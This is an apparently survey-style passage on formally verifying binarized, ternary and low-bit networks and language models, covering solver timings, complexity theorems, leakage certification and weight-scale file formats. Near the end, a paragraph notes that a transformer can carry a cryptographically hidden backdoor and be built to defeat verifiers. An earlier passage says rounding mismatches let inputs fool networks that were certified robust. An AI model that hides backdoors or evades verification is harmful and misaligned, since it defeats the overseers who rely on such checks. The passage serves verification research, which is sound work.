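One-bit networks appear to be much quicker to check than ordinary ones. Jia and Rinard compared their binarized networks with ordinary networks of the same design, which Xiao and colleagues had trained and verified in 2019. The binarized networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify, including the time needed to build each formula. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, verification took an average of 0.175 seconds for the binarized network and 366 seconds for the ordinary one, but the binarized network was less accurate (47% compared with 61%) and provably robust on fewer images (30% compared with 41%). Jia and Rinard copied the times for the ordinary networks from the earlier paper, so the hardware probably differed too, but that could hardly explain a thousandfold gap.

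The low thresholds explain much more of it. On MNIST, with changes of up to 30% of the brightness range, checking Xiao and colleagues' large ordinary network exceeded a two-minute limit on 24% of the images. Checking Jia and Rinard's binarized network of the same design, trained without the threshold penalty, exceeded a one-hour limit on 65% of the images. With the penalty, checking took milliseconds. So a binarized network can be harder to check than an ordinary one trained for verification. Jia and Rinard note that before their work, tools for binarized networks generally scaled worse than tools for ordinary ones.

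*A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) reports a later comparison that is harder to interpret. It used integer programming, with a limit of 120 seconds on MNIST. For changes of up to 10% of the brightness range, verification took an average of 0.22 seconds for the binarized network and 5.47 seconds for the ordinary one. But the average times, timeout rates and provably robust shares given for the ordinary network are identical to those that Jia and Rinard quote from Xiao and colleagues, so the two networks probably differed in design and were verified on different machines.

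Lazarus and Kochenderfer also tested a controller that gives pilots instructions for avoiding a collision. Checking one property took 41.44 seconds for the ordinary network, which satisfied it, and 2.37 seconds for a binarized one, which violated it. Another binarized version, with 8-bit inputs, satisfied the property and took 5.73 seconds to check. Both binarized controllers fitted the training data less well than the ordinary one. Binarizing a network changes its behavior, so a controller that is faster to check may also be worse.

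Low-bit language models have 8-bit or 16-bit activations, so experiments on networks with several bits per number are more relevant to them. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) checked such networks by treating each network's code as ordinary software. Their tool uses an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with rules for arithmetic. They report checking networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. These networks are far smaller than the ones with one-bit activations that Jia and Rinard checked. Sena, Song and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that reducing the number of bits makes verification harder.

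A small example in the same paper shows why the rounded network needs a proof of its own. The network computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\,2x_1-3x_2)+\max(0,\,x_1+4x_2),$$

and the requirement is that the result never falls below 2.7. For x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498, exact arithmetic gives 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745, which is acceptable. With only six binary digits after the point, the result drops to about 2.69, which is not.

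These experiments show that one-bit activations let researchers use fast methods for reasoning about counts, and that these methods work best on networks with few connections and low thresholds. They provide no evidence that one-bit or ternary weights alone shorten the solving time, because none of them changes the number of bits while keeping the zeros, thresholds and accuracy the same.

### Bound propagation on ordinary networks

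Verification tools for ordinary networks instead use bound propagation, which starts with the range of values that each input can take and calculates a guaranteed range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the final ranges exclude every forbidden output, the network meets the specification. This method is fast because it needs no guessing, but the ranges can be too wide. For example, suppose two neurons each copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and a third neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The third neuron always outputs 0, but simple bound propagation uses only the ranges of the two copies, so it calculates a range of −1 to 1. To get a definite answer, a tool can split the problem into cases and calculate tighter ranges for each.

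These tools compete every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest with 8 teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and teams had to choose their settings before the organizers published the final test sets. The number of benchmarks shows how broad this field has become, while work on binarized networks still relies mostly on a few image tasks.

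Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tools based on bounds handle much larger and more varied networks than solver-based methods for binarized networks do. One-bit arithmetic has therefore been the less successful route to verifying larger networks.

Exact checks of binarized networks do have an advantage in reliability. Yang and colleagues point out that tools in the annual competitions have repeatedly given wrong answers, and that ordinary networks still lack a fully verified proof checker. Exact verifiers for ordinary networks also usually treat weights and activations as exact numbers, while real hardware rounds them. Jia and Rinard describe how this mismatch lets someone construct inputs that fool a network that a verifier has declared robust. In a binarized network, the formula describes whole-number counts that the hardware can reproduce exactly, so this mismatch does not arise.

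### The distance to a language model

Jia and Rinard's large CIFAR-10 network is the biggest binarized network in these experiments. Its four convolutional layers produce 32,768, 8,192, 16,384 and 4,096 activations, and three more layers add 512, 512 and 10. In total, the network has 62,474 neurons and up to 2,465,632 weights.

Microsoft's published dimensions for BitNet b1.58 2B4T allow the same calculation. Each of the model's 30 blocks has seven ternary matrices with 22,784 rows in total, and each row acts as one neuron. That makes 683,520 such neurons across the whole model, which has 2,084,044,800 ternary weights.

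| Network | Neurons | Weights | BitNet's neurons, by comparison | BitNet's weights, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the certified 2025 benchmark | 410 | 51,000 | 1,700 times as many | 41,000 times as many |
| Largest checked exactly, from 2020 | 62,474 | 2.47 million | 11 times as many | 845 times as many |
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T, for one token | 683,520 | 2,084 million | – | – |

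A language model with eleven times as many neurons as the image network computes all their outputs again for every token. For a 100-token prompt, a formula would have to describe about 68 million neuron outputs, almost 1,100 times as many as for the image network.

BitNet's neurons are also much more heavily connected. At least 85% of the image network's weights are zero, so it has at most about 370,000 non-zero weights. BitNet has about 1.2 billion, at least 3,300 times as many. Each BitNet neuron adds or subtracts nearly 1,800 inputs on average. In the easiest version of the image network, the average threshold was about 2.

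These ratios are a poor basis for estimating solving time. In Jia and Rinard's experiments, the solver took either milliseconds or more than an hour on the same network design, depending on how they had trained it. A network 800 times larger might therefore take far more than 800 times as long, or it might be easier than expected if its structure suited the solver. But Microsoft did not train BitNet for low thresholds, and the solver was already failing on binarized networks trained without them at a couple of million weights.

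At the end of their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues write that their framework "opens the door to certifying large-scale binarized vision and language models". They propose this as future work and cite a compressed vision model and a machine-translation model as examples. Their compact constraints and checkable proofs would be useful at any size, but the largest network in their benchmark, with 410 neurons, is smaller than the networks other groups had checked five years earlier.

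The remark applies only to binarized networks, so it does not cover BitNet or Bonsai, whose activations have many possible values. Yang and colleagues list networks with several bits per number as a separate extension. To fit their present method, a language model would need one-bit activations throughout. To be checkable in practice, it would probably also need far more zeros and much lower thresholds than BitNet has. Nobody has shown how much of its ability a language model would keep under those restrictions.

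## Whether two or three weight values make the problem easier in theory

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a whole class of problems grows with their size, whereas experiments only show how solvers perform on particular networks. The theorems mostly suggest that limiting weights to a few values does not make networks easier to verify. Networks with ternary weights already include the hard cases, and the difficulty depends much more on the number of neurons, the type of attention and the length of the text. On this point, the theorems contradict an intuition behind much of the interest in low-bit models, which Lazarus and Kochenderfer put this way: "In principle, simpler models should be easier to verify".

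### Grades of difficulty

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that have an efficient method. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check efficiently. The problem of deciding whether some permitted input makes a network give a forbidden output is usually in NP, because the input itself is the evidence and checking it means running the network once. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for everything in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. No known method solves an NP-hard problem efficiently in every case, and most researchers expect that none exists.

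A safety proof must show that no bad input exists. Deciding whether that is true is a problem in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence. One bad input refutes a claim of safety, but nobody knows a form of short evidence that would confirm every true claim.

Three larger classes appear in results about quantized networks and transformers. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence and the time to check it may grow exponentially, for example by doubling with each symbol added to the problem. EXPSPACE allows the memory to grow exponentially. "Hard" and "complete" mean the same for these classes as for NP. Mathematicians have proved that no efficient method exists for NEXPTIME-hard or EXPSPACE-hard problems, whereas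 for NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems this is still a conjecture. Undecidable problems are even harder, because no program can answer them correctly in every case, even with unlimited time.

### Any 3SAT problem as a ternary network

3SAT is the standard NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

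Take the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Writing "not x₃" as 1 − x₃, as before, turns it into

$$x_1 + x_2 - x_3 \ge 0.$$

This is a neuron with ternary weights: +1 for x₁ and x₂, −1 for x₃, and 0 for every variable that isn't in the clause. Other clauses work the same way, with a threshold of 1 minus the number of negations. One more neuron then checks that all the clauses hold. A problem with three clauses becomes this network:

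| Neuron | Clause | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | x₁ or x₂ or not x₃ | x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 0 |
| c₂ | not x₁ or x₃ or x₄ | −x₁ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 0 |
| c₃ | not x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄ | −x₂ − x₃ − x₄ ≥ −2 |
| y (output) | all three | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ ≥ 3 |

If all four inputs are 1, c₃ gets a sum of −3 and outputs 0, so y is 0. If only x₁ and x₃ are 1, the three sums are 0, 0 and −1, so every clause holds and y is 1. The network outputs 1 on some input exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

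The same method turns any 3SAT problem with m clauses into a two-layer network with m + 1 neurons. A verifier that always decided quickly whether such a network can output 1 would also solve every 3SAT problem quickly. Deciding this is therefore NP-hard even for binarized networks with ternary weights, the type that solvers handle best. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, likewise prove NP-completeness by translating Boolean satisfiability into binarized networks.

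### A case where small weights do help

Small weights remove one source of difficulty. Suppose a network has five inputs with weights 19, 26, 43, 58 and 71. One hidden neuron outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 103, another outputs 1 when it is at most 103, and the output neuron outputs 1 only when both do. The network can output 1 only if some of the five numbers add up to exactly 103, as 19, 26 and 58 do. For long lists of long numbers, deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-complete, so a network with only two hidden neurons can be hard to check. With ternary weights, the same network is trivial to check, because the sum depends only on how many inputs with weight +1 are on and how many with weight −1 are on.

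This shortcut extends to a few more neurons. Two inputs with the same weights into every hidden neuron are interchangeable, so a verifier only has to consider how many inputs of each kind are on. With k hidden neurons and ternary weights, there are at most 3ᵏ kinds. Three neurons allow 27 kinds, but 20 neurons allow about 3.5 billion, far more than any layer has inputs. Nearly every input can then be its own kind, in which case the shortcut saves nothing. A 3SAT network has one hidden neuron per clause, so the shortcut soon stops helping as the formula grows.

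### Networks with many-valued activations

Activations in low-bit language models can take many values, so theorems about ReLU networks fit these models more closely. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) studied whether a ReLU network has a real-valued input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another.

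Real-valued inputs create a loophole in the 3SAT construction, because an input of 0.5 is neither true nor false. Sälzer and Lange found that an earlier published proof had failed to close it. Their repair adds two ReLU neurons for each input x and computes

$$\max\left(0,\tfrac12 - x\right) + \max\left(0,x-\tfrac12\right) - \tfrac12 .$$

This equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so a specification that requires it to be 0 for every input rules out all values of x between 0 and 1.

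That proof uses the constants −1, 0, ½ and 1. Sälzer and Lange then proved that the problem stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any positive fractions c and d. Setting c and d to 1 gives ternary weights. Their proof uses simple specifications, in which each inequality restricts only one number.

They also proved hardness for networks whose weights and biases are all −c or c, which covers binary weights. Without zero weights, an input can't be left out of a neuron's sum. The proof therefore supplies each input twice, as x and as −x, and gives both copies the weight c wherever x should have no effect, so that they cancel. The specification has to require that the two copies are negatives of each other, so it must relate different inputs to each other.

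Restricting the weights only slightly limits what these networks can compute, because they can build large weights out of small ones. If two neurons each copy x and pass it to a third with weight +1, the third receives 2x. Repeating the step gives 4x and 8x, and adding 8x, 4x and x gives 13x, which has the same effect as a weight of 13. The network needs extra neurons for this, but not many.

Hard cases also remain when connections are removed. Sälzer and Lange proved NP-hardness for ReLU networks in which each neuron has at most two non-zero input weights. In the experiments on binarized networks, though, removing connections often made solving much faster.

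The number of ReLU neurons does affect how hard the problem is. Each neuron is either on, passing its sum along, or off, outputting zero. Once a verifier has fixed which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can efficiently find a suitable input or show that there is none. With k ReLU neurons, there are at most 2ᵏ on-off patterns to try. Ten neurons need at most 1,024 linear programs, while 300 could need about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If k stays below a fixed limit, the problem is in P, whether the weights have three possible values or millions.

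### Rounding and very wide numbers

Real hardware rounds its results, but exact-number models omit this rounding. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification can apply logical operations to the individual bits of the outputs. For exact-number networks and specifications written as linear inequalities, the problem is only NP-complete. They call their theorem the first theoretical evidence that quantized networks are harder to verify than exact-number ones.

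The proof starts from formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists", such as "for all x there exists a y such that x and y differ". Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. The k "for all" variables have 2ᵏ combinations of values, and the proof packs one bit for each combination into a single activation. It can do this because the problem states the width of each number as a numeral, so a width of 1,048,576 bits takes only seven digits to write.

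No deployed network has activations nearly that wide. At 8 or 16 bits, a bad input is a short list of short numbers that anyone can check by running the network, so the problem is in NP. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that their specifications are more expressive than the usual ones. Their theorem therefore doesn't imply that an 8-bit network is harder to verify than a 16-bit one.

### Transformers and texts of any length

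The networks so far have a fixed number of inputs, whereas a transformer can read texts of different lengths. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a text and return a verdict, as a spam filter does, instead of writing a reply. The problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. More realistic questions, such as whether a filter ever accepts a message containing certain keywords, are at least as hard.

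Whether an idealized encoder accepts at least one text is undecidable. Sälzer and colleagues prove this with a puzzle about arranging square tiles, with rules for which tiles may be neighbors. No program can always tell whether a valid arrangement exists when its size is unlimited. They construct an encoder that reads a text as a list of tiles, row by row. Two layers work out each tile's row and column, a third uses attention to compare the tile with its neighbors, and a fourth collects the results. The encoder accepts a text only if it describes a valid arrangement, so a program that could always decide whether such an encoder accepts at least one text could also solve the puzzle.

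To keep track of positions, this encoder needs more bits per number as the text gets longer, but the number of bits only has to grow as the logarithm of the length. It also uses hard attention, where each position attends only to the positions with the highest score. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves undecidability for an even simpler transformer, which has no information about the order of the tokens. The proof uses transformers' ability to compare how often different tokens occur, and connects it to the undecidable question of whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions.

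Under fixed-width arithmetic, the problem becomes decidable. With a fixed number of bits, attention can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a very long accepted text must contain stretches that can be removed without causing the encoder to reject it. For encoders whose position information repeats at regular intervals, Sälzer and colleagues proved that if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length. A program can therefore try every text up to that length. But for encoders with arbitrary position information, the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard. In that proof, each encoder's bit width is the same for texts of any length, but the encoders for larger puzzles have larger widths.

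Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, found an even higher level of difficulty for transformers with fixed precision and unique hard attention, in which each position attends to exactly one other. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts.

The reason is that a small transformer can be built to accept only very long texts. One example from Bergsträßer and colleagues accepts only texts that list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a symbol after each. It uses attention to compare each number with the one before it. The shortest accepted text contains 16 numbers, and a 20-bit version would require more than a million, although the transformer would be only moderately larger. By stacking such lists as rows, Bergsträßer and colleagues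 obtain transformers whose size grows as a fixed power of n, while the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

Sälzer and colleagues' exponential limit on text length doesn't apply here because Bergsträßer and colleagues use a different kind of attention. It masks later positions and, when several matches are equally good, picks the most recent. Together, these features let attention at one tile retrieve the previous tile in the same column, however far back it is. The small change of picking the earliest match instead moves the problem to a lower complexity class, NEXPTIME.

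Reducing the number of weight values does not make the problem easier in theory. For their hardness proof, Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose weights and constants are all −1, 0 or +1. They do not present this as a result about ternary models, but it means that the problem stays EXPSPACE-complete even if every weight is ternary.

### Translating a transformer into temporal logic

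In the same work, Bergsträßer and colleagues measured how long a logical description of a transformer has to be. They used temporal logic, which describes texts through statements about order, such as "every b comes directly after an a". They proved that each of their transformers has an equivalent formula at most exponentially longer than the transformer's own description, and that some transformers need a formula that is exponentially long. The best previous translation was doubly exponential, meaning the exponent itself could grow exponentially. An equivalent finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states, can be doubly exponential in size. An exact logical description always exists in this setting, but it may be far too long to write down, so it may not yield a readable program.

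Working language models use soft attention, which mixes information from many positions. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) proved that transformers with soft attention, masking and fixed precision can recognize exactly the sets of texts that temporal logic can describe with a single time-related operator, "at some earlier point". In their experiments, transformers trained on such sets generalized perfectly to longer texts, while those trained on other sets made errors. The theorem covers any fixed precision, including the 16 and 32 bits they mention as typical, so a low-bit model does not gain a logical description that a 16-bit model lacks. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how long these logical formulas have to be for soft attention.

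### Ordinary models are finite too

A 16-bit model stores every number in a fixed number of bits, so it is finite in the same way as a model with only three weight values. The theorem that fixed-width encoders are decidable therefore applies to 16-bit arithmetic as well as to 8-bit. The relevant widths are those of the activations and intermediate results, not the weights.

Limiting the length of the text is enough to make the problem decidable, because there are then only finitely many prompts and a computer could in principle run them all. This is as true of a 16-bit model as of a ternary one, so ternary weights don't turn an undecidable problem into a decidable one.

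A length limit makes the problem decidable but not easy. Sälzer and colleagues proved that finding an accepted text of at most n tokens is NP-complete if the problem's size grows in step with n. If the limit is written as an ordinary numeral, so that a few digits can specify a very long text, it is NEXPTIME-complete.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, applied this kind of analysis to whether any prompt up to a given length can make a language model reveal a secret. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, finding a leaking prompt is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. So no general system of short, efficiently checkable safety certificates can exist unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Their proof also builds 3SAT clauses out of threshold units.

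Random sampling makes certification harder still. Suppose the requirement is that no prompt should make the model leak the secret with a probability above 1%. Even for a single prompt, the exact probability can depend on exponentially many combinations of random choices, and the certifier has to bound it for every prompt. If the only random step is a final draw from a table of probabilities the model has already computed, the problem is in co-NP again.

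Feng and Stiller also found transformers that can be certified efficiently. In these, each position combines information from a short stretch of nearby tokens, and then a single attention head looks at the whole text once. With two layers of whole-text attention, certification is co-NP-complete again, even with one head per layer, and BitNet has 30 blocks with attention. The efficient method also assumes a small, fixed vocabulary, because its running time grows roughly as the vocabulary size raised to the length of the stretch. With BitNet's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, even a stretch of ten would make the method impractical.

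The main results rest on different assumptions, so their difficulty grades can't simply be compared:

| Result | Type of network | Numbers | Inputs covered | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and Lange | ReLU, ternary weights | exact | fixed number of real inputs | NP-complete |
| Henzinger and colleagues | quantized | width can be enormous | fixed number of inputs | PSPACE-hard |
| Sälzer and colleagues | encoder, no masking | width grows with the text | texts of any length | undecidable |
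| Sälzer and colleagues | encoder, no masking | fixed width | texts of any length | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | transformer with masking | fixed width | texts of any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Feng and Stiller | any efficient model without randomness | any | prompts of limited length | co-NP-complete |

The last row most closely matches a deployed language model. The theorems about encoders also describe a single pass through the network, while a language model's output is fed back in as input. Lin and Barcelo (2025) point out in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that transformers which write out intermediate steps can in theory carry out any computation. That requires unlimited space, so it too is an idealization.

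### Worst cases and practical cases

NP-hardness means that no method is likely to be fast on every network, but many individual networks may still be easy to verify. SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers on industrial formulas with millions of variables. Jia and Rinard checked some binarized networks in milliseconds, although the general problem for such networks is NP-hard.

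Solvers succeed on industrial formulas largely because of how engineers design chips and software. A chip consists of modules with relatively few wires between them, so many deductions stay inside one module. Fixing a few important variables often determines most of the others. A contradiction may involve only a few of the solver's guesses, and it then rules out a huge number of combinations. Researchers still have no complete theory of which formulas are easy for solvers.

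Narodytska and colleagues set out to use comparable structure in binarized networks, namely their mostly binary weights and their division into layers. Henzinger and colleagues' experiments suggest which kinds of structure matter most. They checked a digit classifier with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit numbers. Before solving, their tool used bound propagation to remove impossible cases and looked for repeated weights so that it could reuse multiplications. It settled 318 of 391 queries with all optimizations on, 88 without the removal of impossible cases, and 316 without the reuse of multiplications.

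Low-bit models have many repeated weights. Two connections from the same neuron have the same weight about 0.4% of the time if the weights are spread evenly over 8-bit values, and at least a third of the time if they are ternary. The experiment suggests that this repetition may help less than knowing in advance what most neurons will do, but it used a 6-bit network, which has fewer repeated weights to exploit than a ternary one.

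Bergsträßer and colleagues see the worst case for transformers as a challenge to overcome. Their hardness proof requires transformers that contain enormous counters, and they suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't contain them. A trained language model probably doesn't need a counter that runs to 10³⁰⁸.

But language models lack much of the structure that makes industrial formulas manageable. BitNet's neurons are densely connected, and attention can connect any position to every earlier one, so there are no obvious modules with few connections between them. Solvers that work only with clauses are also bad at counting. Logicians have known since the 1980s that such solvers need exponentially many steps to prove that n + 1 objects don't fit into n boxes with one object per box. Methods that add up inequalities can prove it in relatively few steps, which is one reason to keep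 a neuron's count intact instead of expanding it into clauses.

Someone can also make a model hard to verify on purpose. Feng and Stiller cite work showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a transformer that others cannot feasibly trigger. Restricting the weights does not prevent this in principle. "And", "or" and "not" can each be written as a neuron with ternary weights, so a ternary network can contain any logic circuit, including one that computes a cryptographic function. A verifier that works well on honestly trained models might still fail on a model designed to defeat it.

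## Scale factors in deployed models and what they do to the logical reading

The formulas for binarized networks stay compact because each neuron reduces to a single count. Whether a neuron in a low-bit language model could be read the same way depends partly on its scale factors. BitNet b1.58 2B4T has one scale factor for each of its 210 ternary matrices. Ternary Bonsai 27B has one for every 128 weights, or about 213 million in total. A single scale factor leaves the count intact, but several in the same row turn it into a weighted sum of counts, which is harder to read and reason about.

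BitNet and Bonsai use 8-bit or 16-bit activations, so neither model would reduce to counts even without scale factors. The effect of the scales alone is easier to see in a hypothetical network with the same scales but one-bit activations.

### What the files contain

BitNet's scale comes in only after the addition. Wang and colleagues compute β, the average absolute value of the original weight matrix, and store it next to the ternary weights. When the model runs, it also finds γ, the largest absolute value among the incoming activations, and uses it to convert them to whole numbers between −128 and 127. Each neuron adds and subtracts these whole numbers, and one multiplication restores the magnitude:

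$$y_i = \frac{\beta\gamma}{127}\sum_j \tilde W_{ij}\,\tilde x_j .$$

If β is 0.02 and γ is 6.35, the factor in front of the sum is 0.001, so a sum of 90 becomes an output of 0.09. Every neuron in the matrix uses the same factor. Wang and colleagues make one exception for models trained across several processors, where each processor calculates a scale for its own part of the matrix. A row split between processors can therefore have more than one scale.

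In Bonsai's format, described in PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, every group of 128 weights shares one 16-bit floating-point scale. The scale adds 16/128 = 0.125 bits to the cost of each weight:

$$\text{binary: } 1 + \tfrac{16}{128} = 1.125 \text{ bits}, \qquad \text{ternary: } \log_2 3 + \tfrac{16}{128} \approx 1.585 + 0.125 = 1.71 \text{ bits}.$$

For 27.3 billion weights, that gives about 3.8 GB and 5.8 GB, close to the company's figures of 3.9 GB and 5.9 GB.

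In practice, ternary files take more than the theoretical minimum of log₂ 3 bits per weight, because computers store whole bits and bytes. The simplest layout gives each weight two bits, which leaves one of the four possible codes unused. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 8B gguf* describes blocks of 34 bytes, with 2 for the scale and 32 for the codes. A code q stands for the weight q − 1, so 0, 1 and 2 mean −1, 0 and +1. Code 3 would mean +2. The ternary models never use code 3, but a verifier that reads the file would have to confirm that it doesn't appear.

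A tighter layout packs five ternary weights into one byte, which works because their 3⁵ = 243 combinations fit within a byte's 256 values. Georganas and colleagues point out that 128 is not a multiple of five, so a group of 128 weights needs 26 bytes instead of 25.6.

| Layout for 128 weights | Codes | Scale data | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 16 bytes | 2 bytes | 1.125 |
| Binary, in Apple's MLX format | 16 bytes | 4 bytes | 1.25 |
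| Ternary, theoretical minimum | 25.4 bytes | 2 bytes | 1.71 |
| Ternary, five weights per byte | 26 bytes | 2 bytes | 1.75 |
| Ternary, two bits per weight | 32 bytes | 2 bytes | 2.125 |

The July model took up about 7.2 GB instead of 5.9 GB because the last layout, the MLX format, stores two numbers per group, a scale and an offset. According to PrismML's *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit*, the offset is always the negative of the original scale, so storing it adds no information.

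A file can also contain more scales than the model has. PrismML publishes a 7.59 GB version of the July model for software that expects groups of 64. This version stores each scale twice. A verifier should merge such duplicates before it builds a formula.

### Why small groups preserve accuracy

A ternary weight doesn't store the size of the original weight, so the scale has to supply it. Suppose 128 weights in a row are all 0.02 or −0.02, and the next 128 are all 0.2 or −0.2. The average absolute value over both groups is 0.11. Dividing by 0.11 and rounding to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1 turns every small weight into 0 and every large one into −1 or +1. Multiplying by the scale then leaves the small weights at 0 and gives the large ones a size of 0.11, about half the original. With a separate scale for each group, 0.02 and 0.2, all 256 weights come back exactly.

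Real weights are less regular, but experiments on converted models show the same effect. *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs* (2026) rounded a language model's weights to 4 bits without retraining it. Replacing group scales with one scale per channel (each neuron's row) raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 43.30 to 140.09. Accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell less, from 64.64% to 61.10%. *SliderQuant* (2026) found that a 2-bit version of Llama 2 7B improved steadily as its groups shrank.

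Smaller groups need more storage, so developers have to balance accuracy against size. *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* (2025) tried groups of 32 to 512 columns, giving each group its own codebook of permitted values instead of a plain scale. Groups of 32 and 64 were slightly more accurate than groups of 128 but made the model larger and slower. Groups of 256 and 512 were noticeably worse, especially at 2 and 3 bits, and the study settled on 128.

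Group size seems to matter less when a model is trained with its low-bit weights. *Ternary Mamba* (2026) trained a ternary version of Mamba, a language model design that processes text recurrently instead of with attention. After 50,000 training steps, perplexity was 20.28 with groups of 64, 20.31 with groups of 128 and 20.34 with groups of 256, differences well within the margin of error. *Ternary Mamba* attributes the limit on quality to the ternary restriction rather than the number of scales. Training can probably adjust the weights to suit coarser scales, which simple rounding can't do. The largest groups tested had 256 weights, so the results don't show that one scale per row would do equally well.

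### One scale moves the threshold

Suppose a neuron has one-bit inputs, c of its statements are true, and a single positive scale s multiplies the count. The neuron outputs 1 when the result reaches a threshold θ. Dividing both sides by s gives

$$s\,c \ge \theta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c \ge \theta/s .$$

With θ = 0.75, the count must be at least 38 when s = 0.02 (37.5 rounded up) and at least 25 when s = 0.03. Like batch normalization, the scale changes the bound in the cardinality constraint but not the constraint's form.

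A negative scale would reverse the inequality, but Georganas and colleagues note that group scales in ternary models are never negative.

If the threshold is zero, the scale β has no effect, because multiplying a sum by a positive number never changes its sign. Ma and colleagues removed all bias terms from the ternary layers of BitNet b1.58 2B4T, so β would have no effect on the logic if a sign function directly followed one of those layers.

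### Two scales in one neuron

Now take a neuron with four one-bit inputs, all with weight +1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ form group A, with a scale of 1.0, and x₃ and x₄ form group B, with a scale of 0.3. The neuron outputs 1 when

$$1.0\,(x_1+x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3+x_4) \ge 1.1 .$$

The table shows the weighted sum for every combination of counts.

| | None active in B | One active in B | Two active in B |
|---|---|---|---|
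| None active in A | 0: fails | 0.3: fails | 0.6: fails |
| One active in A | 1.0: fails | 1.3: passes | 1.6: passes |
| Two active in A | 2.0: passes | 2.3: passes | 2.6: passes |

Two active inputs pass if at least one is in group A and fail if both are in group B. No condition of the form "at least k of these four" can express that, because the result depends on which two inputs are active.

This neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of its four inputs are active and at least one of those is x₁ or x₂. It still has a short logical description despite the second scale, but counting its active inputs is no longer enough to determine its output.

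In a longer row, each group g has its own scale s_g and its own count c_g, and the neuron outputs 1 when

$$\sum_g s_g\,c_g \ge \theta .$$

A weight of −1 works as before: the formula uses the negated input and raises the threshold, now by s_g instead of 1.

In a row of 4,096 one-bit inputs with no zero weights and one scale, the count can take 4,097 values, from 0 to 4,096. Splitting the same row into groups of 128 gives it 32 scales. Each group's count can take 129 values, so there are up to 129³², or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷, combinations of counts. A person can find the four-input neuron's rule by checking all nine combinations. Checking every combination is infeasible for the longer row, and there is usually no reason to expect a rule as short as "at least 38 of these 70".

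Even so, grouped weights have far more structure than ordinary ones. If all 4,096 weights were different decimals, an analysis would have to treat each input separately, which gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations. The 32 groups reduce that to about 2²²⁴, because inputs with the same weight in the same group are interchangeable.

### Weighted thresholds in a solver

Multiplying the four-input condition by ten gives

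$$10x_1+10x_2+3x_3+3x_4 \ge 11 .$$

Researchers call this a pseudo-Boolean constraint. Each true statement contributes a fixed number of points, and the total must reach a threshold. A cardinality constraint is the special case in which every statement is worth the same number of points. These constraints also appear in planning and scheduling, so solvers could handle them long before anyone wanted to verify neural networks.

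Smaller numbers often give an equivalent condition. For example, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 3 holds for exactly the same inputs as the condition above. A solver therefore needs a scale's exact decimals only if they change which inputs satisfy the condition.

One way to give such a constraint to a SAT solver is to translate it into clauses. *CNF Encodings of Cardinality Constraints Based on Comparator Networks* (2019) describes MiniSat+, a solver that chooses among three translations.

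The first describes a circuit that adds the points in binary. Its size grows moderately, but it makes deduction difficult. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2014) traces the problem to the "exclusive or" operations in binary addition. The last digit of a sum, for instance, can stay unknown until the solver has fixed every term that affects it. The solver may therefore make many guesses before it detects that the total can't reach the threshold.

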